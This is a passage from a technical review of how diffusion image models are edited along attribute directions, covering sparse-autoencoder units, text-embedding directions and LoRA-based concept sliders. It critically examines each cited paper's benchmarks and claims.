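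$$\text{EPR}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{other}}+10^{-8}} .$$

$\Delta_{\text{target}}$ is the average absolute change in a classifier's score for the intended attribute, and $\Delta_{\text{other}}$ is the average change over all the other attributes. If an edit changes the smile score by 4 and the other scores by 1 on average, its EPR is 4. The ratio measures side effects directly, unlike CLIP scores and LPIPS. But it ignores signs, so removing a smile counts as much as adding one. It also counts an opened mouth as a side effect of smiling.

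The next table gives the EPR on 32 portraits per attribute, with one unit edited. SwiftEdit is a fast method for editing images from text.

| Attribute | Concept Sliders | Asyrp | SwiftEdit | CASL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.95 | 3.20 | 3.36 | 4.47 |
| Big nose | 1.04 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Young | 0.94 | 1.69 | 1.54 | 1.82 |
| Beards | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.26 | 2.16 |
| Blond hair | 0.76 | 1.17 | 1.30 | 1.39 |

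CASL comes first in every row, but its lead is large only for the smile, and that lead depends on the classifier. The scores above come from ResNet18. With each of three other classifiers, SwiftEdit scored highest on the same smile edits, with 4.52 against CASL's 3.24 on one and 4.68 against 3.63 on another. According to the appendix, EPR values should be interpreted with caution and compared only within one classifier.

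The comparison with Concept Sliders, which train a LoRA for each attribute, is not fair enough to rank the two methods. The sliders ran on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the prompt "a photo of a person", while CASL ran on a model trained on portraits. The test also used slider multipliers of 1, 32, 64, 96 and 128, although the training scale was 1. A weight change at 32 times its trained strength is likely to damage the picture. An EPR near 1 means the smile changed no more than the average unrelated attribute, as one would expect from such damage.

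Asyrp is a better comparison because it also edits the bottleneck of a portrait model. On smiling, both methods had a CLIP score of 0.192, but CASL had a lower LPIPS (0.243 against 0.358) and preserved identity better (0.566 against 0.238, where 1 is a perfect match). This is the best evidence that CASL reduces side effects. The settings still favoured CASL, because its edit strength was tuned by eye for each attribute, while Asyrp's stayed at 1 and Asyrp was trained on only 100 images.

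The paper also contradicts itself on two details needed to repeat the experiment. The dictionary has 65,536 units according to the main text, but the size given in the appendix works out to 16,384. The main text describes adding the shift once during sampling, while the appendix describes adding it at every step between timesteps 999 and 500.

CASL is motivated by the hypothesis that a direction like Asyrp's smile direction is a sum of a few shared features. Mayne et al. (2024), in *Can Sparse Autoencoders Be Used to Decompose and Interpret Steering Vectors?*, give two reasons for doubt, based on work with language models. Editing directions differ from the activations SAEs are trained on, and they can contain negative amounts of a feature, which an SAE's non-negative code cannot represent. CASL avoids both problems by learning a new shift, so it does not test the hypothesis about existing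 directions.

### Units in text-to-image models

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) edited images with the SAEs' own directions. They trained SAEs with 5,120 units each on what four cross-attention blocks add to the image features in SDXL Turbo, a text-to-image U-Net that can generate a picture in one step. Without further training, the SAEs also reconstructed activations well in the four-step version and in the ordinary SDXL model.

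The benchmark used pairs of images generated from the same noise, with prompts that differed in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny". Each edit compared the units active on the two animals, then added some of the pig's units to the bunny and removed some of the bunny's own. For the same perceptual change to the image, measured by LPIPS, this matched the new prompt better than transferring neurons did in every category except deleting an object. Transferring the complete activations was also highly effective, and the SAE edits approached that result as the number of units grew, so the advantage of using units is finer control rather than a stronger edit.

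The bottleneck block had little effect in these tests. One expanding block mattered most for objects and details, and another for colour, material and style. Schaerf and colleagues' bottleneck swaps in Stable Diffusion also had little effect, so the success of h-space on portraits may not extend to large text-to-image models.

Diffusion transformers have no such bottleneck, and their activations make SAEs harder to train. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) studies FLUX.1, which has 12 billion parameters. A few dozen principal components held most of the variance in its activations, and over 99% of the SAE's units never became useful. Rescaling all the components to equal variance reduced that share to under 30%. Some units could then steer images, but only where the prompt already suited them. For example,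 a unit for anime style changed the image for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person".

In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 SAEs on two transformer models. One SAE reproduced 99.97% of the variance using only 1.5% of its units, so good reconstruction is a poor measure of how many features an SAE has found. To choose a unit for an edit such as "red dress", they averaged the image embeddings of the 64 patches that most activated each unit, then picked the unit whose average best matched the text. Subtracting the embedding of "dress" from that of "red dress" improved the choice by favouring the colour over the garment.

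Each of the 1,000 test edits added one unit's direction inside a mask around the object. The baseline used a dense direction computed from the difference between the original image's activations and those of an image generated from the edited prompt.

| Model | Gain from the best single unit, as a share of the dense direction's | LPIPS outside the mask, single unit | LPIPS outside the mask, dense direction |
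|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 86% | 0.166 | 0.147 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 78% | 0.054 | 0.060 |
| SANA (many steps) | 86% | 0.242 | 0.219 |

"Best single unit" means the units chosen from the SAE with the highest average gain. One unit achieves most of the dense direction's effect, but on both SANA models it also disturbs more of the surroundings, so a sparse feature doesn't always give a cleaner edit. Xu and colleagues used the same image-text model to choose units, set the strength of each edit and measure the gain, which probably makes the method look better than it is. They also didn't measure side effects inside the mask, so a unit that made a dress red but also shortened it could still score well.

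### Is a nameable unit a factor?

In the *D-Scope* experiment, units chosen by the patches that activated them produced the requested changes, which weakens CASL's case against unsupervised features. CASL's tables don't compare its units with units chosen this way, so they don't test its claim that unsupervised features match human concepts poorly. Still, being able to name and use a unit doesn't make it a factor-aligned latent.

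A factor has a range of values, whereas an SAE unit usually marks the presence of something. On dSprites, an SAE could describe orientation with 40 units, one for each angle. Each unit would have an exact name, such as "tilted by 36 degrees", but no single unit would cover the full range of angles. Increasing one unit therefore would not rotate the shape smoothly, whereas traversing one latent in a good VAE can smoothly change the shape's position.

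The features an SAE learns also depend on how many the researcher allows. *Sparse Autoencoders for Dense Text Embeddings Reveal Hierarchical Feature Sub-Structure* (Ye et al., 2024) reports "feature splitting" in text embeddings, where one feature in a small SAE divides into several narrower ones in a larger SAE. *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes* (Leask et al., 2024) found that larger SAEs also contain features that smaller ones miss. By contrast, the 3D Shapes dataset has six factors regardless of the size of the model trained on it.

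By the criteria from the toy experiments, SAEs do best at finding factors without labels. Their large dictionaries probably also cover more properties than a few principal components do. SAEs do worst at representing each factor with a single unit, since recognising even a smile reliably takes about 16 of CASL's units. The anime unit in FLUX.1 also fails another criterion, because it doesn't have the same meaning everywhere.

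## Directions in the text embedding

In a text-to-image model, an editor can also change the text embedding, which the U-Net receives through cross-attention at every step. Rewriting the prompt does this but usually changes too much of the picture. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Uncovering the Disentanglement Capability in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, generated a portrait with Stable Diffusion 1.4 from the prompt "a photo of person". When they changed the prompt to "a photo of person with smile" and kept the same starting noise, the new picture showed a different person smiling.

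### Switching prompts partway through

To keep the same person, Wu and colleagues used the neutral prompt from timestep $T$ down to $0.7T$ and the smiling one for the remaining steps. The noisy image is almost all noise at first, so the prompt largely determines the layout. By $0.7T$ the image contains the rough layout of the face, and later steps build on it whatever the prompt. Switching too early risks losing that layout, while switching too late leaves too few steps for the edit to show. The best time also depends on the edit. Switching at $0.8T$ worked for turning a church to red brick, but a Renaissance painting style needed $0.9T$.

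Asyrp applies its smile offset from timestep $T$, during the steps in which Wu and colleagues use the neutral prompt. The offset can preserve the face because the search for it penalises changes to the pixels, whereas images generated from two separate prompts have no similar constraint to keep them alike.

Instead of searching for one switching time, Wu and colleagues then mixed the two embeddings at every step. With $c^{(0)}$ for the neutral embedding and $c^{(1)}$ for the one with the attribute, the model receives

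$$c_t=(1-\lambda_t)\,c^{(0)}+\lambda_t\,c^{(1)}=c^{(0)}+\lambda_t\big(c^{(1)}-c^{(0)}\big).$$

In the second form, the difference between the embeddings is a fixed editing direction, and the method learns only its weight $\lambda_t$ at each of the 50 denoising steps. It chooses the weights by minimising the directional CLIP loss that Asyrp uses plus a perceptual penalty on changes to the picture. Wu and colleagues learned the weights from five generated images per attribute and applied them to new images.

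| Result | Scenes | People |
|---|---|---|
| Worked | Drawing styles, building materials, weather, time of day, cherry blossom, rainbows | Painting styles, younger, tanned, male, smiling, crying, angry |
| Failed | Cake toppings, removing people from a street | Hats, hair colours, earrings |

The failures mostly involve small parts of the picture. Adding a hat, for example, tended to change the person wearing it. Wu and colleagues sorted the edits by looking at the results, so the table shows roughly which kinds of edits the method can make, not how often they succeed.

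They also asked 11 people to compare edited photographs with those from DiffusionCLIP, the fine-tuning method that Kwon and colleagues had used as a baseline. This time the participants judged how well each edit preserved the rest of the picture. Wu and colleagues' method won on almost all questions for six of the eight edits but did worse on the sketch and Pixar styles. DiffusionCLIP often overdid an edit. For example, when it made a church golden, it also turned the sky and the ground gold.

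The evidence that the learned weights are the same for different images is weaker. Wu and colleagues learned them separately on three images and compared the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists with the same proportions. The similarities were 0.88 to 0.94 for smiling and 0.63 to 0.79 for tanning. But two lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a similarity of about 0.75, because all their entries are positive. The optimisation also started from the same weights for every image, which could make the results more similar. The figures for tanning are therefore no evidence of agreement, though the example pictures show similar edits on new images.

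### Changing one person in a group

Mixing whole prompts cannot make one person in a picture older while leaving another alone. Attribute Control, a method published in March 2024, does this by changing only the vector for one word. In "a photo of a woman standing next to a man", it can add an age direction to the vector for "woman":

$$e'_{\text{woman}}=e_{\text{woman}}+\gamma\,\Delta e .$$

The other vectors stay as they were, and the multiplier $\gamma$ sets how much older or younger she looks. The edit adds no computation during generation.

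This works because CLIP's text encoder has a causal mask, which makes each token's vector depend only on that token and the ones before it (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2024, *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*). The vector for "person" can therefore contain information about age in "an old person", but it cannot contain information about the outfit in "a person wearing a colourful outfit".

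The simpler way to find $\Delta e$ uses only the text encoder. It subtracts the vector for "person" in "a young person" from the vector for "person" in "an old person", then averages the result over many similar pairs of prompts. The causal mask limits this method to attributes that can come before the noun. The method can also pick up unrelated changes. For example, a direction for a vehicle's price sometimes turned the car to face the other way.

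The other way trains $\Delta e$ through the image model, again from prompts alone. At each training step, Stable Diffusion XL generates a picture from a neutral prompt and adds noise to it. The model then estimates the clean image three times, with the neutral prompt, "old" and "young". These estimates give a target,

$$\hat x_{\text{target}}(\gamma)=\hat x_{\text{neutral}}+\gamma\,(\hat x_{\text{old}}-\hat x_{\text{young}}),$$

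and training adjusts $\Delta e$ so that the neutral prompt plus $\gamma\Delta e$ gives the same estimate. The multiplier is drawn at random from −5 to 5, so the direction learns to work in both senses and at many strengths. The developers trained each direction for 1,000 steps, although most were close to their final values after five.

The comparison between trained directions and those found by simple subtraction used 100 images per attribute at each strength. With positive multipliers, both kinds gave a similar change in CLIP score for the same overall change to the image. With negative multipliers, the subtraction directions altered much more of the image. The trained directions also reduced the unwanted turning of the car.

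Changing one word's vector does not completely confine an edit to one person. Changing a woman's age also changed the sofa and plants behind her. In a picture of a man and a woman, changing one person's age slightly affected the other's, but setting the two ages separately still gave the full range of combinations. Leaving the direction out for the first 10 of 50 steps substantially reduced the changes to the background, which fits Wu and colleagues' finding about layout. Combining the edit with Prompt-to-Prompt, which reuses the original picture's attention maps, reduced them further but doubled the computation.

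Directions learned on one subject often worked on related ones. In an earlier experiment, the developers took one photograph of a woman and learned a change to its caption's embedding that made the generated picture more like the photograph. They then added only the part of that change for the word "woman" to "man" in another prompt. The man's lips, eyebrows and hair changed in similar ways, but he remained a man. Directions trained with "man", "woman" and "person" also worked on "child", "doctor", "firefighter" and the names John and Jane. The evidence is a large set of example pictures, all with related nouns, so it does not show that an age direction for people would also work on buildings.

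### Phase changes

The experiments with single photographs also showed that these edits are not always smooth. As the developers moved from the original embedding to the learned one in equal steps, the picture generally moved steadily towards the photograph. But when the total change was large, most of it sometimes happened over a small part of the path. They call these jumps "phase changes" and conclude that the embedding space is smooth locally but not globally.

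The text encoder runs only once, before the interpolation begins, and the path between the two embeddings is a straight line, so the jump must come from how the image model responds to the changing vectors. One possible explanation is that a small change in an early denoising step sends the later steps towards a different layout, but these experiments don't test it.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (Ekin and Gandelsman, 2026) addresses the same unevenness. Its method computes a direction from pairs of prompts, then searches for multipliers that make each picture differ from the next by about the same perceptual distance. The search is needed because equal steps in the embedding do not give equal steps in the picture. It adds a multiplier in the middle of the largest gap and moves the others to even out the steps. The method also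 discards multipliers that take the result too far from the original image, because a large enough shift changes other attributes.

A direction can therefore have a consistent meaning around an ordinary prompt but not across the whole embedding space, whereas the unit for horizontal position in a good dSprites VAE has the same meaning throughout the latent space.

### Singular vectors of a single prompt

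Finding a direction by contrasting prompts requires naming an attribute. Yu and colleagues instead looked for directions within the embedding of a single prompt. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, this embedding is a matrix $e$ with one row for each of 77 tokens, including the padding added to short prompts.

CLIP's padding tokens attend to the words before them, so they carry information about the prompt. When Yu and colleagues masked all the words of "A photo of dog" and left the padding, the model still drew a dog. It stopped when they also masked the first few padding tokens. Masking most of the later padding had little effect on whether a dog appeared.

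They then decomposed the whole matrix:

$$e=U\Sigma V^{\top}.$$

For the prompt "A photo of car", editing along the first right singular vector changed the car from outdated to sporty. The edit worked in both directions, and its strength could vary continuously. Yu and colleagues report that almost all the singular vectors have a meaning, but they show only selected pictures, without ratings or a comparison with random changes.

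The formula also makes the result harder to interpret. For the $k$-th right singular vector $v_k$, the method computes $ev_k=\sigma_ku_k$, which is one number per token, and expands it to the size of $e$. If expanding means copying that number across the columns, as the dimensions suggest, the edit is

$$e+\gamma\,\sigma_k\,u_k\mathbf 1^{\top},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a list of ones and $\gamma$ is the strength. All the numbers in a token's vector then go up by the same amount, and the vector $v_k$ no longer appears. What distinguishes one edit from another is how much it shifts each token. The edits based on left singular vectors have the opposite form, because they add a multiple of $v_k$ to every token. The car results may well be real, but they don't show that $v_1$ is a direction from outdated to sporty.

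Yu and colleagues also describe PCA as a special case of their method. Unlike PCA, their decomposition doesn't subtract the average row first, so the leading singular vector can mostly reflect what all the tokens have in common. The directions are also specific to one prompt, because changing its wording changes the matrix and therefore its singular vectors.

The same paper describes an edit that is easier to explain, in which only the vector for "dog" is replaced with the vector for "cat". This kept the background that a rewritten prompt would have lost. When Yu and colleagues instead learned 77 mixing weights, one per token and constant over time, the weights closely matched this replacement. Their method preserves the layout by choosing which part of the embedding to change, whereas Wu and colleagues choose when to change it.

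### Embeddings learned from a classifier

Some attributes are hard to describe in a prompt without changing other things in the image. *Instructing Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Classifier-Guided Semantic Optimization* (Chang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the description with a classifier. The method, CASO, is unrelated to CASL, the sparse-autoencoder method.

CASO learns one embedding $e_a$ for each attribute, such as bushy eyebrows, and leaves Stable Diffusion 1.5 unchanged. For each training photograph, it adds a moderate amount of noise, makes one noise prediction with $e_a$ as the prompt, and decodes the estimate of the clean image. It then adjusts $e_a$ so that a classifier detects the attribute in that estimate. A second loss keeps the estimate close to the original photograph. About 20 photographs are enough to learn an edit, though Chang and colleagues got better results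 with 100 to 200, and training the classifier takes far more labelled data.

The learned embedding replaces the prompt in classifier-free guidance, which multiplies the difference between the predictions with and without the embedding by a chosen factor. A negative factor reverses the edit, so the embedding for bushy eyebrows can also make them sparse. The same embedding produces a different guidance difference for each image, so it is a direction in a looser sense than a fixed offset in h-space.

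Here too, the starting time depends on the edit. Chang and colleagues start subtle edits, such as those to eyebrows, between $0.3T$ and $0.1T$, and changes of species between $0.9T$ and $0.8T$. They report LPIPS for eight edits, and the last column gives the lowest value among the methods they compared. Cycle-Diff is a prompt-guided editing method.

| Edit | CASO | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
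| Older | 0.16 | 0.10 (Cycle-Diff) |
| Moustache | 0.13 | 0.17 (NoiseCLR) |
| Gender | 0.20 | 0.20 (NoiseCLR) |
| Lipstick | 0.18 | 0.19 (NoiseCLR) |
| Cat to dog | 0.43 | 0.40 (Cycle-Diff) |
| Dog to cat | 0.42 | 0.48 (Cycle-Diff) |
| Cat to tiger | 0.45 | 0.47 (Cycle-Diff) |
| Tiger to cat | 0.34 | 0.40 (Cycle-Diff) |

CASO has the lowest value for five edits and ties on one, so Chang and colleagues overstate their case when they say it beats the other methods. The table also doesn't measure whether the moustache or the tiger appeared.

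Their theoretical argument does not show that the edits are free of side effects either. They argue that training aligns $e_a$ with the attribute's class average in the classifier's last feature layer. In support, they show that cats edited into dogs end up near the average dog, but they measure this with the classifier's own features. If the classifier partly relies on masculine features to recognise moustaches, making a face more masculine will also move it closer to the classifier's average for faces with moustaches.

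When Chang and colleagues regenerated cat photographs in 10 steps, the learned "cat" embedding reduced FID from 85.4 to 39.0 (lower is better). With dogs and 50 steps, the learned embedding made almost no difference, with scores of 50.6 and 50.9. Chang and colleagues take the improvement for cats as a sign that an embedding captures the animals' overall structure as well as their label. Capturing that structure helps reconstruction, but a latent aligned with a single factor would capture only that factor.

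### Does the direction belong to the language encoder?

The edits in this space involve two networks. If $d$ is a direction in the text embedding and $J$ is the matrix of rates at which the picture responds to the embedding, a small edit changes the picture by approximately

$$\Delta x\approx\gamma\,J\,d .$$

When $d$ comes from contrasting prompts, it depends on the text encoder, while $J$ depends on the image model. Either can cause a side effect. The direction for age may also partly encode gender, or the image model may change gender even when the direction encodes only age.

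Several results suggest that editing directions come from the text encoder. Ekin and Gandelsman find working directions without using the image model. When their prompts contrasted young women with old men, the age direction also changed gender, and balanced prompts gave a cleaner edit. *Text Slider* (2025) places a LoRA inside the text encoder and trains it without passing gradients through the diffusion model. *SAEdit* (2025) trains a sparse autoencoder on text embeddings and describes its directions as usable with different image models. *Attribute Token Arithmetic* (2026) finds such directions in visual autoregressive models, which don't use diffusion, and uses one to make a cake more apple-shaped.

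On this evidence, *SCALEX* (2025) is partly right that text-embedding directions "primarily reflect language priors" and give little insight into the image model's internal structure. But the image model clearly causes some of the effects. In the picture of the ageing woman, the sofa and plants changed even though only the vector for "woman" was edited. The importance of timing and the phase changes also come from the image model, because the text encoder finishes running before denoising starts. Kwon and colleagues' portrait model had a smile direction even though it had no text encoder.

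Directions can also come from the image model's side. *ELROND* generates two pictures from the same prompt and computes how the vector for one word would have to change to move the model's estimate from the first picture towards the second. If $f$ is that estimate and $z^{(j)}$ the compressed second picture, the gradient is

$$g=2J^{\top}\big(f-z^{(j)}\big).$$

Multiplying the difference between the pictures by $J^{\top}$ removes any part of it that the word cannot control. PCA or a sparse autoencoder then reduces thousands of the resulting gradients to a few directions.

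The method was tested on a small diffusion model of geometric shapes whose varying attributes were known. The gradients occupied an estimated three dimensions for squares, which matched their three varying attributes. The estimate was also correct for triangles, at four, but too high for circles, at eight instead of six. The recovered space covered 94% to 97% of the true one for all three shapes, but only 73% of the space recovered for circles was correct. These results are good evidence that the gradients find the right space, but they do not show that the individual directions match size, colour or position. Locatello and colleagues proved that the same ambiguity exists for VAEs.

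Training four small text-to-image models on such shapes could separate the effects of the text encoder from those of the image model. Two would use a text encoder trained on sentences in which "large" and "red" often occur together, and two would use an encoder trained on sentences without that link. Within each pair, one image model would be trained on images in which large shapes are mostly red, and the other on images in which large shapes come in every colour. The experimenter would subtract the embedding of "a small shape" from that of "a large shape", add the difference to the embedding of a neutral prompt, and measure the size and colour of the shapes each model generates.

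The entanglement would come from the image model if the shapes turned red only in the models trained on large red shapes, and from the text encoder if they turned red only with the biased encoder. The most informative case is the biased encoder with unbiased images, because the image model might learn to compensate for the encoder's bias on prompts it has seen but fail when an edit moves the embedding outside the range of those prompts.

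Attribute Control includes a partial version of this experiment. Directions learned on Stable Diffusion XL still worked when added to the embeddings of other models that share one of its text encoders, including one that does not use diffusion. This supports the encoder's role, but the paper shows only example pictures, and the image models may have learned similar associations from their training data. An experiment would have to vary those associations deliberately to tell the two explanations apart.

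## Concept sliders: directions trained into the weights

Concept sliders change the image model, unlike directions in the text embedding. Each slider is a small set of extra weights for one attribute, and the user chooses its strength when generating an image. Gandikota and colleagues introduced the method in November 2023 and tested it mainly on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), with some experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

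### Low-rank changes to a weight matrix

The extra weights take the form of a LoRA, a technique from language models that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed to avoid storing a full copy of a model for every task. A layer with weight matrix $W_0$ normally turns its input $x$ into $W_0x$. LoRA freezes $W_0$ and adds a second path:

$$h=W_0x+\Delta W x=W_0x+BAx .$$

The rank $r$ is the number of rows in $A$ and columns in $B$. If $W_0$ is 1,280 by 1,280, it holds about 1.6 million numbers. At rank 4, $A$ and $B$ together hold 10,240, or 0.6% as many. Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. Hu and colleagues guessed that the change a model needs for a new task has low rank, and found that a rank of one or two could be enough even in GPT-3. Adding $BA$ to $W_0$ after training lets the model run as fast as the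 original.

A slider adds a multiplier, so the weights become $W_0+\gamma\,\Delta W$. The direction is fixed in the space of weights, but its effect on the activations is not. The rank-one case shows this most simply. There, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ a single row $a^{\top}$, so the layer's output shifts by

$$\gamma\,\Delta W x=\gamma\,(a\cdot x)\,b .$$

The shift always lies along $b$, but its size and sign depend on the input. If $a\cdot x$ is 2 at positions that show a face and 0 at positions that show the sky, the slider changes the face and leaves the sky alone. A fixed offset added to the bottleneck can't adapt to the input this way. In this respect a slider is closer to Asyrp's small network, which computes a new offset from each image's activations.

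A slider's effect also depends on the prompt, because a LoRA on the key and value matrices in cross-attention acts on the text embedding. The same slider therefore produces different shifts for "doctor" and "barista".

Nor does doubling $\gamma$ double the edit. Two successive layers with no nonlinearity between them already give

$$(W_2+\gamma\Delta W_2)(W_1+\gamma\Delta W_1)=W_2W_1+\gamma(\Delta W_2W_1+W_2\Delta W_1)+\gamma^2\Delta W_2\Delta W_1 .$$

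The last term is nine times as large at $\gamma=3$ as at $\gamma=1$. A real U-Net has many more layers, with nonlinear steps between them, and runs once per timestep.

### From attribute likelihoods to noise predictions

Suppose the slider should make people older. Gandikota and colleagues start from a target concept $c_t$ ("person"), an attribute to strengthen, $c_+$ ("old person"), and one to weaken, $c_-$ ("young person"). They want a new distribution of images $X$:

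$$P_{\text{new}}(X\mid c_t)\;\propto\;P(X\mid c_t)\left(\frac{P(c_+\mid X)}{P(c_-\mid X)}\right)^{\eta}.$$

The ratio is high for images that fit "old" much better than "young". If it is 4 for one portrait and 1 for another, then $\eta=1$ multiplies the first portrait's frequency relative to the second by 4, and $\eta=2$ multiplies it by 16.

Nobody can compute these probabilities directly, but Bayes' rule turns them into something the model can estimate. It gives $P(c_+\mid X)=P(X\mid c_+)P(c_+)/P(X)$, and likewise for $c_-$. In the ratio, $P(X)$ cancels, and $P(c_+)/P(c_-)$ does not depend on the image. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient with respect to $X$ leaves

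$$\nabla\log P_{\text{new}}(X\mid c_t)=\nabla\log P(X\mid c_t)+\eta\big[\nabla\log P(X\mid c_+)-\nabla\log P(X\mid c_-)\big].$$

A diffusion model's noise prediction estimates exactly this kind of gradient for a noisy image, multiplied by $-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$. Every term has the same factor, so it drops out:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c_t)+\eta\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c_+)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c_-)\big].$$

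The last step is an approximation, because reweighting clean images and then adding noise does not generally give the same distribution as reweighting the noisy images. The target therefore may not produce exactly the distribution in the first formula.

Each training step partly denoises random noise under the prompt "person" to get a noisy image $x_t$. The frozen model then makes the three predictions that form the target, and training adjusts the LoRA so that the model with the LoRA applied predicts the target from the prompt "person" alone. In practice, Gandikota and colleagues sum the difference over extra prompts that name attributes to preserve, such as race.

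The bracketed term has the form of classifier-free guidance, with an opposite prompt in place of the empty one. But a slider has to reproduce this difference with one fixed set of weights, and their low rank limits how many special cases they can cover.

### Learning from pairs of images

Some changes are hard to put into words, such as a particular eyebrow shape. For these, Gandikota and colleagues use pairs of pictures, $x^A$ before the change and $x^B$ after it. They add noise $\epsilon$ to both and minimise

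$$\|\epsilon_{\theta-\Delta W}(x_t^A,t)-\epsilon\|^2+\|\epsilon_{\theta+\Delta W}(x_t^B,t)-\epsilon\|^2 .$$

The model learns to denoise the "before" pictures when the multiplier is negative and the "after" pictures when it is positive. At the start of training, the gradient for $\Delta W$ is the ordinary training gradient for $x^B$ minus the one for $x^A$. Whatever the two pictures share, such as the person's identity and the background, tends to cancel, as it did in Haas and colleagues' expression directions.

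The method still depends on good pairs. If everyone in the "after" pictures also has brighter lighting, the slider will learn the lighting too.

### The multiplier and the late start

Gandikota and colleagues say that raising the multiplier has the same effect as retraining with a larger $\eta$. This is plausible for small edits, because the prediction then changes almost in proportion to $\gamma$. At higher settings, the nonlinear terms above make the two effects differ.

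A strong slider active from the first step can also change the picture's layout, so Gandikota and colleagues keep the multiplier at zero for the early steps. They tested different starting times on 2,500 images at a fixed strength. Starting earlier gave a larger change in CLIP score but a higher LPIPS, and starting between timesteps 850 and 750 (out of 1,000) gave the best balance on average. Wu and colleagues' prompt switching worked best at similar times. Starting later weakens the edit at a given multiplier but lets the user raise the multiplier further before the picture becomes distorted.

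### Strength and damage

The main test compares sliders with two other methods on 2,500 images per attribute. Prompt-to-Prompt adds a word to the prompt and reuses attention maps. Gandikota and colleagues built the other baseline, "Composition", which starts with the neutral prompt and later adds the noise prediction for a prompt such as "old person". Each cell gives the change in CLIP score, then LPIPS.

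| Attribute | Prompt-to-Prompt | Composition | Slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.10 / 0.15 | 3.14 / 0.13 | 3.93 / 0.06 |
| Hair | 3.45 / 0.15 | 5.14 / 0.15 | 5.59 / 0.10 |
| Sky | 0.43 / 0.15 | 1.55 / 0.14 | 1.56 / 0.13 |
| Rust | 7.67 / 0.25 | 6.67 / 0.18 | 7.60 / 0.09 |

The slider clearly wins on both measures for age and hair, and is practically tied with the composition baseline for the sky. For rust, its edits are no stronger than Prompt-to-Prompt's, which contradicts the claim in the text that sliders consistently reach higher CLIP scores. But because the two methods are nearly equal in strength there, rust gives the fairest comparison of damage, and the slider changed the picture only about a third as much as Prompt-to-Prompt did.

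Negative multipliers work less evenly. Across 15 sliders at 12 strengths, attributes with a natural opposite, such as expensive and cheap, changed by similar amounts in both directions. Attributes like glasses did not, because a face without glasses has none left to remove.

Gandikota and colleagues trained an eye-size slider on image pairs, then measured the area of the eyes directly with a face-parsing network instead of relying on CLIP. Textual Inversion and Custom Diffusion teach a model a new concept from example pictures.

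| | Increase in eye area | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 184% | 0.03 |
| Slider | 175% | 0.06 |
| Custom Diffusion | 97% | 0.23 |
| Textual Inversion | 81% | 0.21 |

The slider nearly matched the change in its training pairs. The other two methods also learned accidental features of the examples, such as blond hair and blue eyes. But they weren't designed to learn from a contrast, so the result is better evidence for the value of pairs than for LoRA.

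### Controls borrowed from StyleGAN

Image pairs can also come from another generator. Gandikota and colleagues took three units from a StyleGAN trained on faces, which control the cheekbones, the width of the left side of the face, and the distance between the eyes. They varied each unit to produce image pairs and trained a slider on each unit's pairs. The sliders made similar changes in Stable Diffusion's pictures.

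StyleGAN's units matter here because they resemble the factor-aligned latents of a good small VAE. The transfer shows that a diffusion model can learn to make such changes through a small adjustment to its weights. It doesn't show that the diffusion model already had a matching unit, because the training pairs had already isolated each change. The evidence also consists of selected pictures, with no measurement of whether the cheekbone slider also moved the eyes.

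### Other prompts and many sliders at once

Gandikota and colleagues also tested sliders trained for "person" on prompts such as "doctor", "man", "woman" and "barista". They give no separate scores for these prompts, so it is unclear whether the effect weakened on any of them. Later work suggests that the prompt does matter. The *VIBE* team (2026) used sliders on SDXL to produce training pictures for an image editor that follows written instructions. One slider worked poorly on average, so they restricted it to scenes that already suited the concept, such as forests.

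To combine sliders, one adds their weight changes:

$$W=W_0+\sum_k\gamma_k\,\Delta W_k .$$

Gandikota and colleagues show a grid of meals in which one slider makes the food look more cooked and another makes it look more like fine dining. They also apply as many as 50 sliders to one picture, one after another, with some trained from text, some from image pairs and some from StyleGAN. They state that this doesn't reduce image quality, but their evidence is a row of pictures that still look good. They didn't measure whether the first slider's attribute was still present after they added the other 49.

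Chen, Wei and Yin (2026) measured this in *Measured Sliders* for small combinations of their own sliders. These control brightness, saturation, warmth, contrast and tint, which simple formulas can compute from the pixels. All the requested attributes moved the right way in 96.7% of pairs and 86.1% of triples. If failures were independent, each attribute would have succeeded about 98% of the time in pairs and 95% in triples, so each slider became less reliable as more were combined. These sliders were trained together, with a penalty for changing each other's attributes. Separately trained sliders lack this penalty, and the pictures made with 50 at once are weak evidence that they all keep working.

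### Better hands and the realism study

Two sliders aim to improve quality instead of changing a chosen attribute. One of them, the hand slider, strengthens a prompt about realistic hands with five fingers and weakens one about poorly drawn and distorted hands. Gandikota and colleagues generated 150 images with SDXL alone and 150 with the slider, using the same prompts and starting noise. A majority of raters found distorted hands in 62% of the ordinary images and 22% of the slider's images. The difference is too large to blame on chance, and it suggests that SDXL could often draw a proper hand but did not do so by default. The raters judged only the hands, so the study doesn't show what else the slider changed.

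The second slider, "repair", targets warped objects, floating parts and blur. Raters who saw the original and adjusted images side by side chose the adjusted one as more realistic in 80.39% of cases. The main text gives this figure for 250 pairs, but the appendix gives it for all 300 pairs collected, with 250 remaining after answers with generic comments were removed. No whole number of pairs out of either total gives 80.39%, so the figure may be a percentage of individual answers.

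FID improved when the slider was moved towards more distortion, even though people preferred the repaired images. Because FID scores whole sets of images, it also reflects their variety and overall look. A slider that fixed every warped chair but made the pictures more alike could therefore have a worse FID. Gandikota and colleagues didn't test that explanation. The human ratings are better evidence of which picture looks less flawed, since that is what people were asked.

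### FreeSliders: the same formula without training

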